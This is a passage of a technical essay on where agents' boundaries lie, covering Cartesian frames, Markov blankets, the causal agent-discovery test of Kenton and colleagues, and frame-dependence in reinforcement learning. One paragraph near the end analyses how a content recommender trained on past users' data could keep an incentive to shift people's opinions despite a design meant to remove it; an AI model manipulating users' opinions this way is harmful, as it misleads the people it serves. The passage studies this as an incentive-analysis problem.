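The robots' frames still match when $W$ records the number of pushes, which is more informative than the cart's movement. They don't match under the most detailed $W$ because it records which robot did what. If $W$ records only which robot, if either, pushed alone, the frames match again, but robot 1's pushing corresponds to robot 2's *holding*. Both actions leave the same two possibilities, that robot 1 pushed alone or that neither robot did so. An isomorphism between frames therefore doesn't guarantee that matching options are the same kind of action.

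If $W$ records only robot 1's action, robot 2 can ensure only what is bound to happen anyway. Robot 1 can ensure that too, so there is a morphism from robot 2's frame to robot 1's but none in the other direction.

The frames also treat the camera differently from the earlier model of the cart, where "moved" and "not moved" were robot 1's observations. In its one-turn frame, robot 1 can't observe whether the cart moves, because its own action partly determines this. It doesn't control the movement either, because it can prevent it by holding but can't ensure it.

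What an agent can observe may also depend on how much detail $W$ includes. In an example from *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, a machine receives a number and has to say whether it is prime. It can work out the answer, which makes it hot, and then answer correctly or incorrectly. It can also give either answer without thinking and stay cool, or waste energy and give either answer while hot. If $W$ leaves out the heat, the machine can observe whether the number is prime, because it has an option for every way its answer could depend on that fact. If $W$ includes the heat, it can't, because it has no option that always gives the correct answer and keeps it cool. Working out the answer would make it hot.

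### Teams and their members

Someone who treats the robots as a single agent gives that agent both actions to choose. Its frame has four rows, one for each pair of actions, and a single column, because $W$ records nothing else:

$$D:\ \begin{array}{c|c} & \text{(nothing else varies)}\\ \hline \text{both push} & PP\\ \text{only 1 pushes} & PH\\ \text{only 2 pushes} & HP\\ \text{both hold} & HH \end{array}$$

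The general definition of a subagent uses a game within a game. $C$'s agent is a *subagent* of $D$'s agent if there is a third frame $Z$, whose "worlds" are the options of $D$'s agent, such that playing $Z$ and then $D$ is equivalent to $C$. If $x$ is a row of $Z$, $y$ is a column of $Z$ and $f$ is a column of $D$, the combined game has rows $x$, columns $(y, f)$ and entries

$$x \diamond (y, f) = (x \cdot y) \star f.$$

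*Subagents of Cartesian Frames* illustrates this with a football player. The player and the teammates together determine what the team does, and the team interacts with the opponents and the referee. From the player's point of view, the environment consists of the teammates and everything outside the team.

For robot 1, the rows of $Z$ are its own actions, the columns are robot 2's actions, and each entry is the team's option for that pair of actions. Playing $Z$ and then $D$ gives exactly $C_1$. Swapping the robots' roles gives $C_2$, so each robot is a subagent of the team.

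Garrabrant and colleagues call this kind of subagent *multiplicative*, because the team's options are combinations of the members' options. An *additive* subagent faces the same environment with fewer options, like the driver after she promises not to take the country road. They prove that every subagent is a multiplicative subagent of some additive subagent of the larger agent, so one can always get from the larger agent to the smaller one by first giving up some options and then splitting the remaining choice among members.

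The result for the robots is weaker than it looks. A one-column frame that lists every world in $W$ is a superagent of *every* frame over $W$, so being a subagent of this team is no distinction. Nor does it help to insist on multiplicative subagents. Consider this frame:

$$\begin{array}{c|cc} & \text{1 pushes} & \text{1 holds}\\ \hline \text{robots do the same} & PP & HH\\ \text{robots differ} & PH & HP \end{array}$$

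It contains all four worlds, and each of the team's options is a combination of one row and one column, so its agent is also a multiplicative subagent of the team. Yet neither robot alone chooses whether the two do the same thing. We can use the definition to confirm that a proposed division of the team is consistent, but not to identify the division that follows the robots' casings.

Two agents can be subagents of each other. In another example from *Subagents of Cartesian Frames*, Alice and Bob are a team that must choose cake or pie. Alice leads, and can choose cake, choose pie or leave the decision to Bob. As a member of the team, she is its subagent. But if she commits to choosing herself, she has the same two options as the team, and Bob no longer affects the outcome. The team is therefore equivalent to this committed version of Alice, which makes it her subagent. In the ordinary sense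 of "part", two different things can't be proper parts of each other, so "subagent" covers more than parts and wholes. The example doesn't settle whether a team is really an agent.

Coarse worlds also make teams harder to reconstruct. In his Alignment Newsletter summary of the theory, Rohin Shah imagines two people who can each press a button, where $W$ records only whether somebody pressed it. Each person's frame shows that something else might press the button, but not whether that is the other person or a third. The cart example has the same problem. If the cart also needed a push from a third robot, robot 1's table would have extra columns for the third robot's actions. These would all duplicate existing columns, and deleting them would leave the same two-by-two table. The two robots' coarse frames therefore don't determine whether the pair can move the cart without help.

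The theory also has operations for moving a boundary. *Externalising* a choice moves it from the agent to the environment, and *internalising* does the reverse. The engineer who moved a machine's battery inside the boundary internalised whatever the battery determines. The two operations don't always cancel out. As Shah points out, externalising the weather in an ordinary person's frame changes nothing, because the weather is already outside the person, but internalising it afterwards produces an agent that decides whether it rains.

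### Decision theory and small worlds

Decision theorists usually take a set of acts as given and ask which is best. Garrabrant and colleagues propose to study the acts themselves, including how they change with the level of description and how several agents' acts combine. They hope this will help with the problem of small worlds. People make decisions with simplified models, and the statistician Leonard Savage asked what guarantees that the best act in a simplified model would also be best in a more detailed one.

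The cart example shows how the guarantee can fail. Suppose robot 1 wants the cart to move. If $W$ records only the movement, pushing is never worse than holding. If $W$ also records who pushed, it includes a world in which robot 1 pushes, robot 2 doesn't, and robot 1 has wasted its battery, so robot 1 might do better to hold.

Converting the detailed table to the simple one only requires replacing each entry with its coarse version. The reverse is harder because "not moved" could be any of three detailed worlds. Garrabrant lets the environment choose among them, so each column of the new table combines an old column with a rule that selects one detailed world for each coarse world. Coarsening the new table gives back the original, apart from duplicate columns.

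But this can't restore information that the coarse table has lost. Robot 1 pushes in $PH$, yet the environment may now select $PH$ as the meaning of "not moved" even in the row where robot 1 holds. A modeller has to know more about the situation to rule this out.

Garrabrant and colleagues expect their hopes for small worlds to hold, but they don't prove that any act stays best under refinement. The frames can't yet rank acts in general, because they contain no probabilities. The robots push with different probabilities, but the tables above omit this, so agents with isomorphic frames may still be ones that should make different predictions. Garrabrant and colleagues leave a probability measure over the environment's options to future work, and they expect adding a theory of utility to be more straightforward.

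The other main application is to the relation between individual and group rationality. Some philosophers hold that rational individuals can form irrational groups, and that irrational individuals can form rational ones. One way to test this is to call a group rational if its members' learning strategies succeed, but the group then has no acts of its own. Frames can give the group its own options, so that it can be judged by the same standard as its members, such as whether it maximises expected utility. The group's options may also differ from those of any member. If $W$ records only whether the cart moved, the two robots together control the movement, though neither does alone. This is an advantage in setting up the question, but answering it would again require probabilities and utilities.

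### Time, choice and the search for agents

Frames have no built-in time, but a modeller can represent a sequence of decisions by letting the agent's options be whole policies and the worlds be whole histories. Shah uses a game of chess to explain the difficulty this creates with observation. Alice plays first and can see Bob's first move before making her second. But in her frame for the whole game, she can't observe Bob's first move, because her own first move can't depend on it. Externalising Alice's first move leaves an agent that makes only her later moves and can observe Bob's first move.

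Repeating this step gives a sequence of frames, one for each stage of the game. As the game proceeds, Alice loses control of the moves she has already made and gains the ability to respond to Bob's. The same method works for the robots. Externalising robot 1's first action makes the camera's first reading observable to the part of robot 1 that acts on the second turn. This is an attractive way to recover the ordinary idea of an input, but the modeller must first decide which facts belong to which moment.

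A frame assumes a set of options that the agent can freely choose among, so the theory doesn't explain how an agent whose actions have causes could have acted differently. Shah therefore describes frames as a model of agency "from the inside" and notes that they don't apply directly to deterministic physical laws.

Almost anything can be treated as the agent. In Shah's example, the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, and its environment "chooses" whether the ice sheets melt. The world is hot if both happen, neutral if one does and cool if neither does. By the definitions above, the atmosphere can ensure that the world is at least neutral and can prevent it from being hot. Shah picked the example because it is unnatural, and he warns readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network. Someone who has only a record of a physical system's behaviour has no list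 of options, so they have to look for the boundary in the statistical and causal relations among the system's parts.

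## Statistical and causal tests for where an agent ends

Someone who has only a record of a system's behaviour can look for a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables such that conditioning on them makes the variables inside the blanket statistically independent of those outside. Someone who can also experiment on the system can test whether any part of it would behave differently if that part's actions had different effects. A rock passes only the statistical test. Both tests require someone to choose the variables first, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

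### Shielding the inside from the outside

Divide a system's variables into an inside $I$, sensors $S$, actuators $A$ and an outside $E$. The sensors and actuators form a Markov blanket around the inside if

$$P(I, E \mid S, A) = P(I \mid S, A)\; P(E \mid S, A).$$

Once you know the state of the sensors and actuators, learning about the outside gives you no more information about the inside, and vice versa.

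Consider a crude thermostat in a room that is equally likely to be cold or warm. Its sensor reads correctly with probability 0.9. A relay inside registers the same as the sensor with probability 0.8, and the heater switch obeys the relay with probability 0.9. If you know only that the room is cold, the probability that the relay registers "cold" is 0.74. If you know only that the room is warm, it is 0.26. So the room carries information about the relay. Now suppose you also know that the sensor reads "cold" and the heater is on. The probability that the relay registers "cold" is then

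$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1} \approx 0.97,$$

whether the room is cold or warm. The sensor and switch screen the relay off. If damp air could get in and jam the relay directly, the two rooms would give different answers and the blanket would fail.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in 1988 for Bayesian networks, diagrams in which an arrow runs from each variable to those that depend on it directly. In such a network, a variable's blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. For example, if either a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm, then once you know that the alarm rang, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely. The earthquake therefore belongs in the burglary's blanket. Someone who knows the values of all the variables in a blanket can ignore the rest of the network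 when estimating the variable it surrounds.

### Friston's membranes

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has given blankets a much larger role in his free energy principle, a theory of how living things persist. Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, explains that an organism exists only while quantities such as its temperature stay within tolerable limits. It therefore has to avoid sensory states that would be very improbable for a creature of its kind. With $y$ for the sensory states, $x$ for their hidden causes, $p$ for a model of how the causes produce the sensations, and $q$ for a current guess about the causes, the free energy is

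$$F = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(x) - \log p(x, y)] = D_{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x \mid y)\big) - \log p(y).$$

The term $D_{KL}$ measures how far the guess is from the best possible one and is never negative. $F$ is therefore never less than $-\log p(y)$, the improbability of the sensations. An organism can lower $F$ by improving its guess, which is perception, or by acting so that it receives less surprising sensations.

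The Markov blanket separates an organism's internal states from the outside. The outside influences the internal states only through sensory states, and the internal states influence the outside only through active states. A theorist can therefore treat the internal states as holding a guess about outside states they don't interact with directly. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) call the literature's characterisation of sensory and active variables an interesting contribution.

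Friston illustrated the idea with a simulated "primordial soup". Particles drifted through a viscous fluid and acted on one another at short range, and a third of them could not affect the others electrochemically. The particles settled into a blob. Friston listed which particles electrochemically affected which, labelled the eight most densely connected ones "internal", and identified their parents, children and children's other parents as the blanket. In space, the blanket particles surrounded the internal ones like a cell membrane.

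*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, raises three objections to the membrane in Friston's simulation. First, the forces were short-range and the particles tightly packed, so any particle's influences were bound to be its neighbours. Second, the list of influences left out the simulation's Newtonian forces without explanation. Third, the blanket appeared only after Friston had decided which particles were internal. The paper illustrates this last objection with a network of twenty variables, where moving the label "internal" from one variable to the one beside it changes the blanket, so a blanket can't be used to determine what is internal.

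Bruineberg and colleagues' larger complaint is that the literature confuses models with the things they represent. They distinguish *Pearl blankets*, which are features of a scientist's model, from *Friston blankets*, which are supposed to be physical borders. In one paper they quote, Friston and a co-author write that a boundary "can be described as a Markov blanket", but a page later they write that the boundary *is* a Markov blanket and that the organism will dissolve if it loses this blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues don't rule out a theory of physical borders, but they argue that its conclusions would come from extra assumptions about the world, not from the mathematics of conditional independence.

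This seems right, though blankets still have some use as evidence. If a well-tested model of a cell contains a blanket, something in the cell probably keeps its inside and outside apart, and a biologist could look for it. One reply to Bruineberg and colleagues is that there is only one kind of blanket, and what it corresponds to depends on the model. If the model's variables are the contents of adjacent regions of space, the blanket may well be a spatial border.

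A rock also has a Markov blanket, because heat and pressure reach its middle only through its outer layers, which screen the middle off. Bruineberg and colleagues quote a 2018 paper according to which any system with a Markov blanket counts as "some rudimentary (or possibly sophisticated) 'agent'" that is optimising the evidence for its own existence. Friston denies, however, that a candle flame has a blanket, because the flux of gas molecules destroys any pattern at its surface almost at once. A test that admits rocks and excludes flames is a reasonable way to pick out durable objects, but most durable objects aren't agents.

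### Measuring the leaks

No real boundary fully separates its inside from its outside, so an exact Markov blanket is an idealisation. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no test for a blanket with a quantity that varies from place to place and equals 1 where the required independence is complete. It argues that the free energy principle applies only where this quantity is below 1, because if the inside and outside share no information, the state of one cannot serve as a guess about the state of the other. The principle would then be a local regularity rather than a general law.

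Another proposal measures leaks in each direction separately. It divides the whole state of the world at time $t$ into an environment $E_t$, a passive boundary $P_t$ that the environment mainly controls, an active boundary $A_t$ that the organism mainly controls, and the organism's interior or "viscera", $V_t$. Leakage inwards and outwards is then

$$\text{infiltration}_t = \text{Mut}\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \mid V_t, A_t, P_t\big),$$
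$$\text{exfiltration}_t = \text{Mut}\big((P_{t+1}, E_{t+1});\, V_t \mid A_t, P_t, E_t\big).$$

Here $\text{Mut}(X; Y \mid Z)$ is the information, in bits, that $Y$ gives about $X$ when $Z$ is already known. Infiltration is the information the environment gives about the organism's next state beyond what the organism's own present state, including its senses, already gives. Exfiltration is the reverse, as when someone reads a person's brain directly instead of waiting for them to speak.

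For example, suppose a machine stores one bit, which normally never changes. A magnetic storm is blowing half the time, at random, and during a storm the bit flips with probability 0.1 at each step. Somebody who can see the machine but not the weather expects a flip with probability 0.05. If nothing else leaks and $H(p)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event of probability $p$, the infiltration is

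$$H(0.05) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(0.1) \approx 0.286 - 0.235 \approx 0.05 \text{ bits per step.}$$

The modeller then has to combine the results from each time step, and the choice of method can change the verdict. If a person suffers one concussion a decade, their boundary is excellent when judged by the average but poor when judged by the worst moment.

The proposal also requires the organism to behave as if it were following a decision rule, which predicts its next interior and actions from its present interior, actions and perceptions alone. If such a rule predicts perfectly, infiltration is zero. The organism survives as long as its choices keep both the boundary and the rule working. A boundary can still open without being violated. For example, when two single-celled paramecia exchange DNA, each lets in the other's material, but neither violates the other's boundary if both opened according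 to their own rules.

This definition is meant to pick out living systems, which may not be very agent-like, so failing to pick out agents isn't a fault in it. But it doesn't obviously exclude the rock. Almost any function with the right inputs and outputs can serve as a decision rule, and ordinary physics supplies one by predicting the rock's next state from its present state and the state of its surface. This rule also preserves the rock's boundary very well.

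The division into active and passive parts is also open to some doubt, because parts of a boundary may respond to both sides, like a hand in a handshake, or to neither. A defender of the proposal suggests assigning each feature to whichever side controls it more, as measured by the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among joint contributors. This always produces a division, but it doesn't show that the two parts are natural kinds.

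A more serious problem is that the leakage depends on which histories the modeller thinks possible. In Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life, some patterns, called gliders, move across the screen. If the modeller considers only worlds that contain a lone glider, many silly ways of dividing up the screen leak hardly anything, because so little happens. If some histories also contain bullets that the glider survives, the silly divisions should start to leak. But the modeller has to decide how many bullets there are and where they come from. One suggestion is to start from the world's stable mechanisms, such as a gun that fires in random directions, and let them determine which histories are likely. The modeller would then need a causal model as well as a record of what happened.

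### A blanket for a grasshopper

Agents move, and it isn't obvious that a Markov blanket can move with them. Suppose each variable describes the contents of one small region of space at one moment, and a grasshopper is about to hop left or right, depending on where a shadow falls. A boundary that encloses both landing places will also enclose some empty air, and one that encloses neither will leave the grasshopper outside. No fixed set of regions will contain all of the grasshopper and nothing else whichever way it hops.

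The modeller can't solve this by waiting to see which way the grasshopper hops. A Markov blanket is a fact about probabilities, and she has to draw it before learning the values of the variables. Once she knows every value, any set of variables would pass the test, because no variable could give her further information about any other. She could instead include a variable for the grasshopper's state wherever it is, but then she has already found the grasshopper and doesn't need the blanket. The argument first appeared in support of the claim that attempts to define agents' boundaries with Markov blankets are doomed.

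A critic replied that this applies only to *structural* blankets, which consist of variables already in the network. Conditional independence makes sense for any random variable, including one that the modeller computes from the others. The temperature of the grasshopper's surface is a complicated but valid function of the contents of all the regions, because the surface could be in any of them. The modeller can also know that the surface temperature, lighting and so on form a blanket without knowing where the surface is. The person who published the original argument later agreed that it needlessly assumed a tidy relation between blankets and a causal model, and withdrew the claim.

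The reply shows that a suitable blanket can exist, but not how to find one. A program that starts with the contents of each region must choose from an enormous number of functions, most of them useless. A variable that records everything about the inside always passes, because once you know it, the outside gives you no further information about the inside. The search therefore needs a further requirement, such as a small blanket or a function that keeps working as the animal moves. Even the critic thought the simplest version of the theory was missing something about where the agent is.

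Computed variables also lack a clear direction of influence. In a network of regions, the direction of each influence distinguishes inputs from outputs, but an arbitrary function of all the regions has no place in that network. A possible repair is to build a second, coarser causal model and require that each intervention in it match some intervention in the detailed model. The grasshopper's surface would then have causes and effects of its own, but the test would again be causal rather than statistical.

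### Several blankets at once

Perhaps we shouldn't expect a test to find a single boundary. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy holds that the mind begins at the sensory receptors and ends where the brain's predictions about movement leave it, mainly in the spinal cord. Clark objects that in living things the Markov property picks out "neither a unique nor a stationary boundary". Cells have Markov blankets, and so do the organs and animals they make up. Theorists emphasise different blankets depending on what they want to explain.

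In one of Clark's examples, people whose faces had been stiffened with Botox were slower to read sentences about emotional events. A later study found that increasing the feedback from people's faces had the opposite effect. Someone explaining how people read such sentences therefore has reason to include the face in the system, while someone explaining how a nerve fires doesn't. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* (Kirchhoff and Kiverstein, 2019) goes further and argues that the mind's boundary is nested, exists at many scales and sometimes includes objects in the environment.

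Having many boundaries is harmless if each is used to answer a different question. But it means that the independence condition can only rule out proposed boundaries that fail it. The theorist then has to choose among the rest according to what they want to study.

### Systems that would have acted differently

People who build causal models usually assume that changing one mechanism doesn't change the others. For example, the rule that relates air temperature to altitude is the same in Nepal and in the Netherlands, although far more of Nepal is high up. But if a firm learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price, it will probably change its pricing rule.

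*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this sort of dependence to detect agents. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy in response to a change in how its actions affect the world. A definition based only on what a system does might count a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe as an agent trying to stop the water. Under the paper's definition, the rock is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

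Kenton and colleagues explain their method with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right ($D$), but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up on the side it chose ($X$) with probability 0.75 and slips to the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse scores 1 if it finds the cheese ($U$). If the mouse goes right, its chance of success is

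$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7,$$

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.3. Somebody who watches a well-practised mouse sees it always go right, which is just what they would see if the mouse had a bad left leg.

To separate these explanations, the method pairs each ordinary, or *object-level*, variable with a *mechanism variable*, which specifies how the object-level variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of $X$ is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism of $U$ is the rule for placing the cheese, and the mechanism of $D$ is the mouse's decision rule. An experimenter can intervene on either kind of variable. Moving the mouse by hand in a single trial changes an object-level variable and gives the mouse no chance to adapt. Putting the cheese mostly on the left in every trial changes a mechanism, which the mouse can learn about. The mouse's chance of success on the right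 falls to 0.3, so it starts going left, while the mouse with the bad leg keeps going right.

### From experiments to players

An agent can respond to something without valuing it for its own sake. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually ended up on the wrong side, the mouse would change its choice, but its footing matters to it only as a means. Kenton and colleagues separate means from ends by cutting connections. Suppose the experimenter makes the mouse's chance of finding cheese the same wherever it ends up. The mouse then no longer adapts to the ice. Nothing in the model depends on the cheese, so there is no connection to cut there, and the mouse still adapts to where the cheese is.

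A second cut tests whether the mouse adapts because of what its choice will do. If the experimenter makes the mouse's final position independent of its choice, the mouse should stop adapting to the cheese's location too. An arrow from one mechanism to another is *terminal* if it survives when the experimenter cuts off the first variable's effects and disappears when she cuts off the second's.

1. Hold all but two variables fixed, including the mechanisms. Vary one of the two, and draw an arrow to the other if its probabilities change. Repeat this for every pair.
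2. Use the two cuts to find out which arrows between mechanisms are terminal.
3. If a variable's mechanism has a terminal arrow coming in, label the variable a decision. If it has one going out, label it a utility, meaning something that a decision aims at. Everything else is chance.
4. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect their mechanisms, directly or through others.

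The result is a game with labelled moves, goals and players, even though the experimenter did not know at the start whether there were any players. In a system where $X$ simply causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $Z$, the procedure finds no players.

One example in the paper is actor-critic, a common machine learning design with two agents. An *actor* picks an action, and a *critic* estimates how much reward each action would bring. The action affects the state of the world, which determines the reward. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, and the critic's penalty is proportional to the square of the error in that estimate.

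Suppose that going left brings a reward of 2 and going right brings 5. The critic estimates these rewards correctly, and the actor goes right. The experimenter swaps the effects of the two actions but holds the critic's rule fixed. The actor still goes right, because the critic's estimate for right is still higher. When she lets the critic adapt, it learns to estimate 5 for left and 2 for right, and the actor goes left. So there is an arrow from the state's mechanism to the critic's rule and one from the critic's rule to the actor's rule, but none directly from the state's mechanism to the actor's rule.

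There are two terminal arrows, one from the critic's accuracy to the critic's rule and one from the actor's score to the actor's rule. They don't connect, so the procedure finds two agents. This matters because a seemingly reasonable diagram of the same system treats the actor as mere machinery. An analyst who applied the standard single-agent method to that diagram would conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward, though in any ordinary sense it is. Kenton and colleagues also give a coarser diagram, which they accept as accurate too, that leaves out the critic's estimates and has one agent choosing actions for the sake of reward.

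Each of the two robots at the cart pushes with a fixed probability, whatever the cart does. If an engineer rebuilt the cart so that it moved only when both robots held, neither would change its policy. By this test there are no agents at the cart, although the robots have actions, observations and policies and so fit the formal definition of Abel and colleagues.

### What the experimenter must assume

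Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct game, but only under demanding conditions. The experimenter must be able to measure and set every variable and every mechanism, and to make each variable depend on its causes in any way she chooses. Strictly, measuring a decision rule takes infinitely many trials. The agents must find out about each change and respond with the best available policy in every situation, given what the others do. They must also break ties in a fixed order, or a switch between two equally good policies would look like a reaction to the experiment.

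Some of these conditions matter less than others. The procedure can still find a decision if the agent adapts only well enough for the change to show, though it may then also mislabel other things as decisions. If the agent can't adapt during the experiment, or never finds out about the change, the procedure can't distinguish it from a rock.

Another condition is that each agent's decisions and utilities form a separate cluster, which rules out teams whose members share a utility. Suppose the robots at the cart can learn and share the goal of moving the cart. Terminal arrows run from this one goal to both decision rules, so the procedure assigns both decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues find the same error in a game where a robot tries to help a human whose preferences it can't see directly. The procedure merges the human and the robot into one agent because they share a utility.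 The researchers hope to fix this by taking into account what each decision-maker knows. For now, the number of agents the procedure finds at the cart depends on whether the robots share a utility, even if nothing else about them differs.

The procedure can also fail to identify an agent. Suppose Red's choice affects only Blue's payoff, and Red's payoff depends on Blue's choice. Red might have a good reason to adopt one policy over another, because Blue may respond to it. But the procedure holds Blue's policy fixed when it tests Red's, so Red's choice has no effect on Red's payoff. It therefore labels Red's decision and utility as chance.

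Kenton and colleagues conclude that what counts as a decision or a utility also depends on the frame, meaning which variables the modeller includes. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, and somebody builds the thermometer, which then reads correctly or doesn't. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is its utility. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out correctness instead makes the thermometer the utility. None of these descriptions is unreasonable. Their advice on choosing variables includes making it clear how to measure and change each one, and ensuring that no value of one variable logically rules out a value of another.

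A correct game can also leave out something important. Kenton and colleagues discuss a system that recommends content to people. To discourage it from changing their opinions, its designers reward it for the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. The design looks safe because the game contains no path from the recommendation through the user's changed opinion to the reward. But if the designers trained the model on data about past users, its predictions depend on how people react to recommendations. If people reacted differently, the predictions would change, and so would the system's policy. The arrows between mechanisms show this dependence, which the game omits.

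### A rock, a thermostat and a grasshopper

The rock in the pipe has a good Markov blanket but doesn't adapt, so the causal test seems the better guide to agency in this case. That test can give a different answer if the modeller widens the system. Suppose a plumber chose the rock to stop a leak. If the pipe had been wider, the plumber would have chosen a bigger rock, so the plumber and rock together pass the test.

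Kenton and colleagues say much the same about thermostats. If somebody altered a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They make the same distinction between a trained machine-learning policy, which no longer changes, and the training process, which would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

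The two tests therefore give different answers about the thermostat's extent as well as its status. Its blanket runs through its sensor and switch, a few centimetres apart on a wall. The system that passes the causal test also includes the office that designed it, which may be in another country and may have closed long ago. Kenton and colleagues argue that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. That seems correct as an explanation of why a thermostat's behaviour suits its purpose, but it gives no obvious point at which the thermostat ends, since the designers were shaped by their teachers, and all of them by evolution.

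A grasshopper raises the same issue if its hop is a fixed reflex. If shadows became harmless and open ground dangerous, an individual that couldn't learn would keep hopping the wrong way, while its descendants might evolve to do better. Under the causal test, the agent would then be the lineage, which has no skin to mark its boundary. If the individual can learn, it passes the test on its own and counts as an agent, as most people would expect.

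But the causal test doesn't locate the grasshopper any better than the blanket does. In the mouse example, the variables are the mouse's choice and position, which are already defined to track the mouse. If the only variables were the contents of each patch of ground, no single variable would represent the direction of a hop, and an experimenter could test every patch without finding a decision. For a moving animal, both tests need someone to construct variables that stay with it, and neither provides a way to do this without knowing which animal to follow.

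## One agent or several

If someone has to choose the variables before any test can find an agent, the number of agents in a system may also be that person's choice. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues more generally that whether a system is an agent at all depends on arbitrary commitments that an observer makes beforehand. Agency does seem to depend on such commitments, but it is doubtful that they are arbitrary, because some lead to better predictions than others.

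### The argument from frames

The argument takes its definition of agency largely from the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A system is an agent if it has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal.
2. To check these conditions, an observer needs a boundary, a set of causal variables, a standard for what counts as a meaningful goal, and a standard for what counts as adapting.
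3. The observer's choice of each is arbitrary.
4. Once there is a boundary, being an agent is simply a matter of meeting the other three conditions.
5. So whether a system is an agent depends on the observer's four choices, which together make up a *reference frame*.

The claim about *individuality* is that nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick may be part of what the person perceives and acts on, or part of what the person uses to perceive and act. One might object that this isn't relativity, because the person and the person-plus-stick are two different things and would naturally have different properties. The researchers anticipate this objection and say that their argument doesn't rest on individuality alone.

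A separate claim is that an agent is the source of its own actions. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does something, but the energy came from the ball and its operator. A bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of its own movement. An observer needs a causal model to make this distinction precise, and Kenton and colleagues accept that their own test depends on which variables the model includes. They conclude that in some cases one plausible set reveals an agent and another doesn't.

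Goals are even easier to attribute. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° behaves as if it had the goal of setting the room to 20°. A reward function that always gives zero is consistent with any behaviour, so behaviour alone never determines a goal. Whether a policy that gives a fixed response to each input is adaptive depends on whether any change of output counts as adapting, or only a change in the policy.

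### What changes when the boundary moves

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that some central quantities of reinforcement learning depend on where one draws the boundary between agent and environment. Programs that learn video games from the screen often shrink the image first. An analyst can count the shrinking as part of the game or as part of the player without changing how the program learns.

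Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, A and B, and one action, which gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner can consider only one hypothesis, that the action is worth 0.5 everywhere. If A and B are different states of the environment, the hypothesis is always wrong by 0.5, so its mean squared error is 0.25. But if a preprocessing step hides the difference between A and B, and the analyst counts that step as part of the environment, there is only one state. Its reward is random and averages 0.5, so the hypothesis is exactly right.

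With unlimited data and a single action, a standard result guarantees the learner an average reward of at least $v^\star - 2\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $v^\star$ is the best possible average and $\epsilon$ is the mean squared error of the best available hypothesis. The two boundaries give

$$0.5 - 2\sqrt{0.25} = -0.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5 - 2\sqrt{0} = 0.5.$$

The learner really gets 0.5 either way. The first guarantee is worthless, since no reward is below zero.

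A simplified version of another of Jiang's cases shows that the best policy can change too. A robot goes through door 1 or door 2, finds a lamp, and presses a green or a red button. It scores 1 if the button matches the lamp's colour and 0 otherwise. The lamp is green with probability 0.9 behind door 1 and 0.6 behind door 2. The robot's camera records colour, but a converter turns the image grey before the image reaches the decision-making program.

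If the converter belongs to the agent, the agent sees colour, and its best policy is to match the lamp. This always scores 1, whichever door the agent chooses. If the converter belongs to the environment, the agent sees only grey, and its best policy is to take door 1 and press green.

The *Bellman error* also changes. This is the gap between an estimate of an action's value and the expected reward plus the estimated value of whatever comes next. Here nothing comes after the button. Suppose the robot estimates that pressing green behind door 1 is worth 0.9. If it sees only grey, this is exactly right. If colour counts as part of the observation, the action is really worth 1 when the lamp is green and 0 when it is red, so the mean squared error is

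$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.9)^2 + 0.1 \times (0 - 0.9)^2 = 0.09.$$

| | Converter in the agent | Converter in the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | Either door, then match the lamp | Door 1, then green |
| Score of the best policy | 1 | 0.9 |
| Mean squared Bellman error of the estimate | 0.09 | 0 |
| Score of "door 1, then green" | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The last row is the same in both columns because it describes what happens when a particular policy runs. The "best policy" differs because the boundary determines which policies the agent can choose from. This matters in practice because a demonstrator who sees colour has no reason to prefer door 1, so a learner that sees only grey can't tell from the demonstrations which door to take.

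Jiang also gives an analysis that replaces assumptions about particular states with assumptions about averages over ordinary data, and its guarantees are the same under every boundary. Some frame-dependence therefore comes from how a theory is written, and a theorist can remove it.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* cites a proposition of Jiang's for its claim about boundaries, but the proposition proves instead that no finite sample of ordinary data can settle whether the learner's hypotheses include the true one. For example, one world might use a fair coin to decide the payoff each time, while another gives each situation a fixed payoff of 0 or 1. If no situation occurs twice in the sample, the two worlds look identical. This helps the argument from frames, since we can't always tell by watching whether the environment is random or the learner is missing a distinction. But someone who can restore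 the same situation and try again will soon find out.

### A realist reply

A realist about agents can accept that every count needs a frame. A pack of cards is one pack and 52 cards, and neither number is arbitrary once someone has said what to count. The realist disputes premise 3, and there are two good reasons to reject it.

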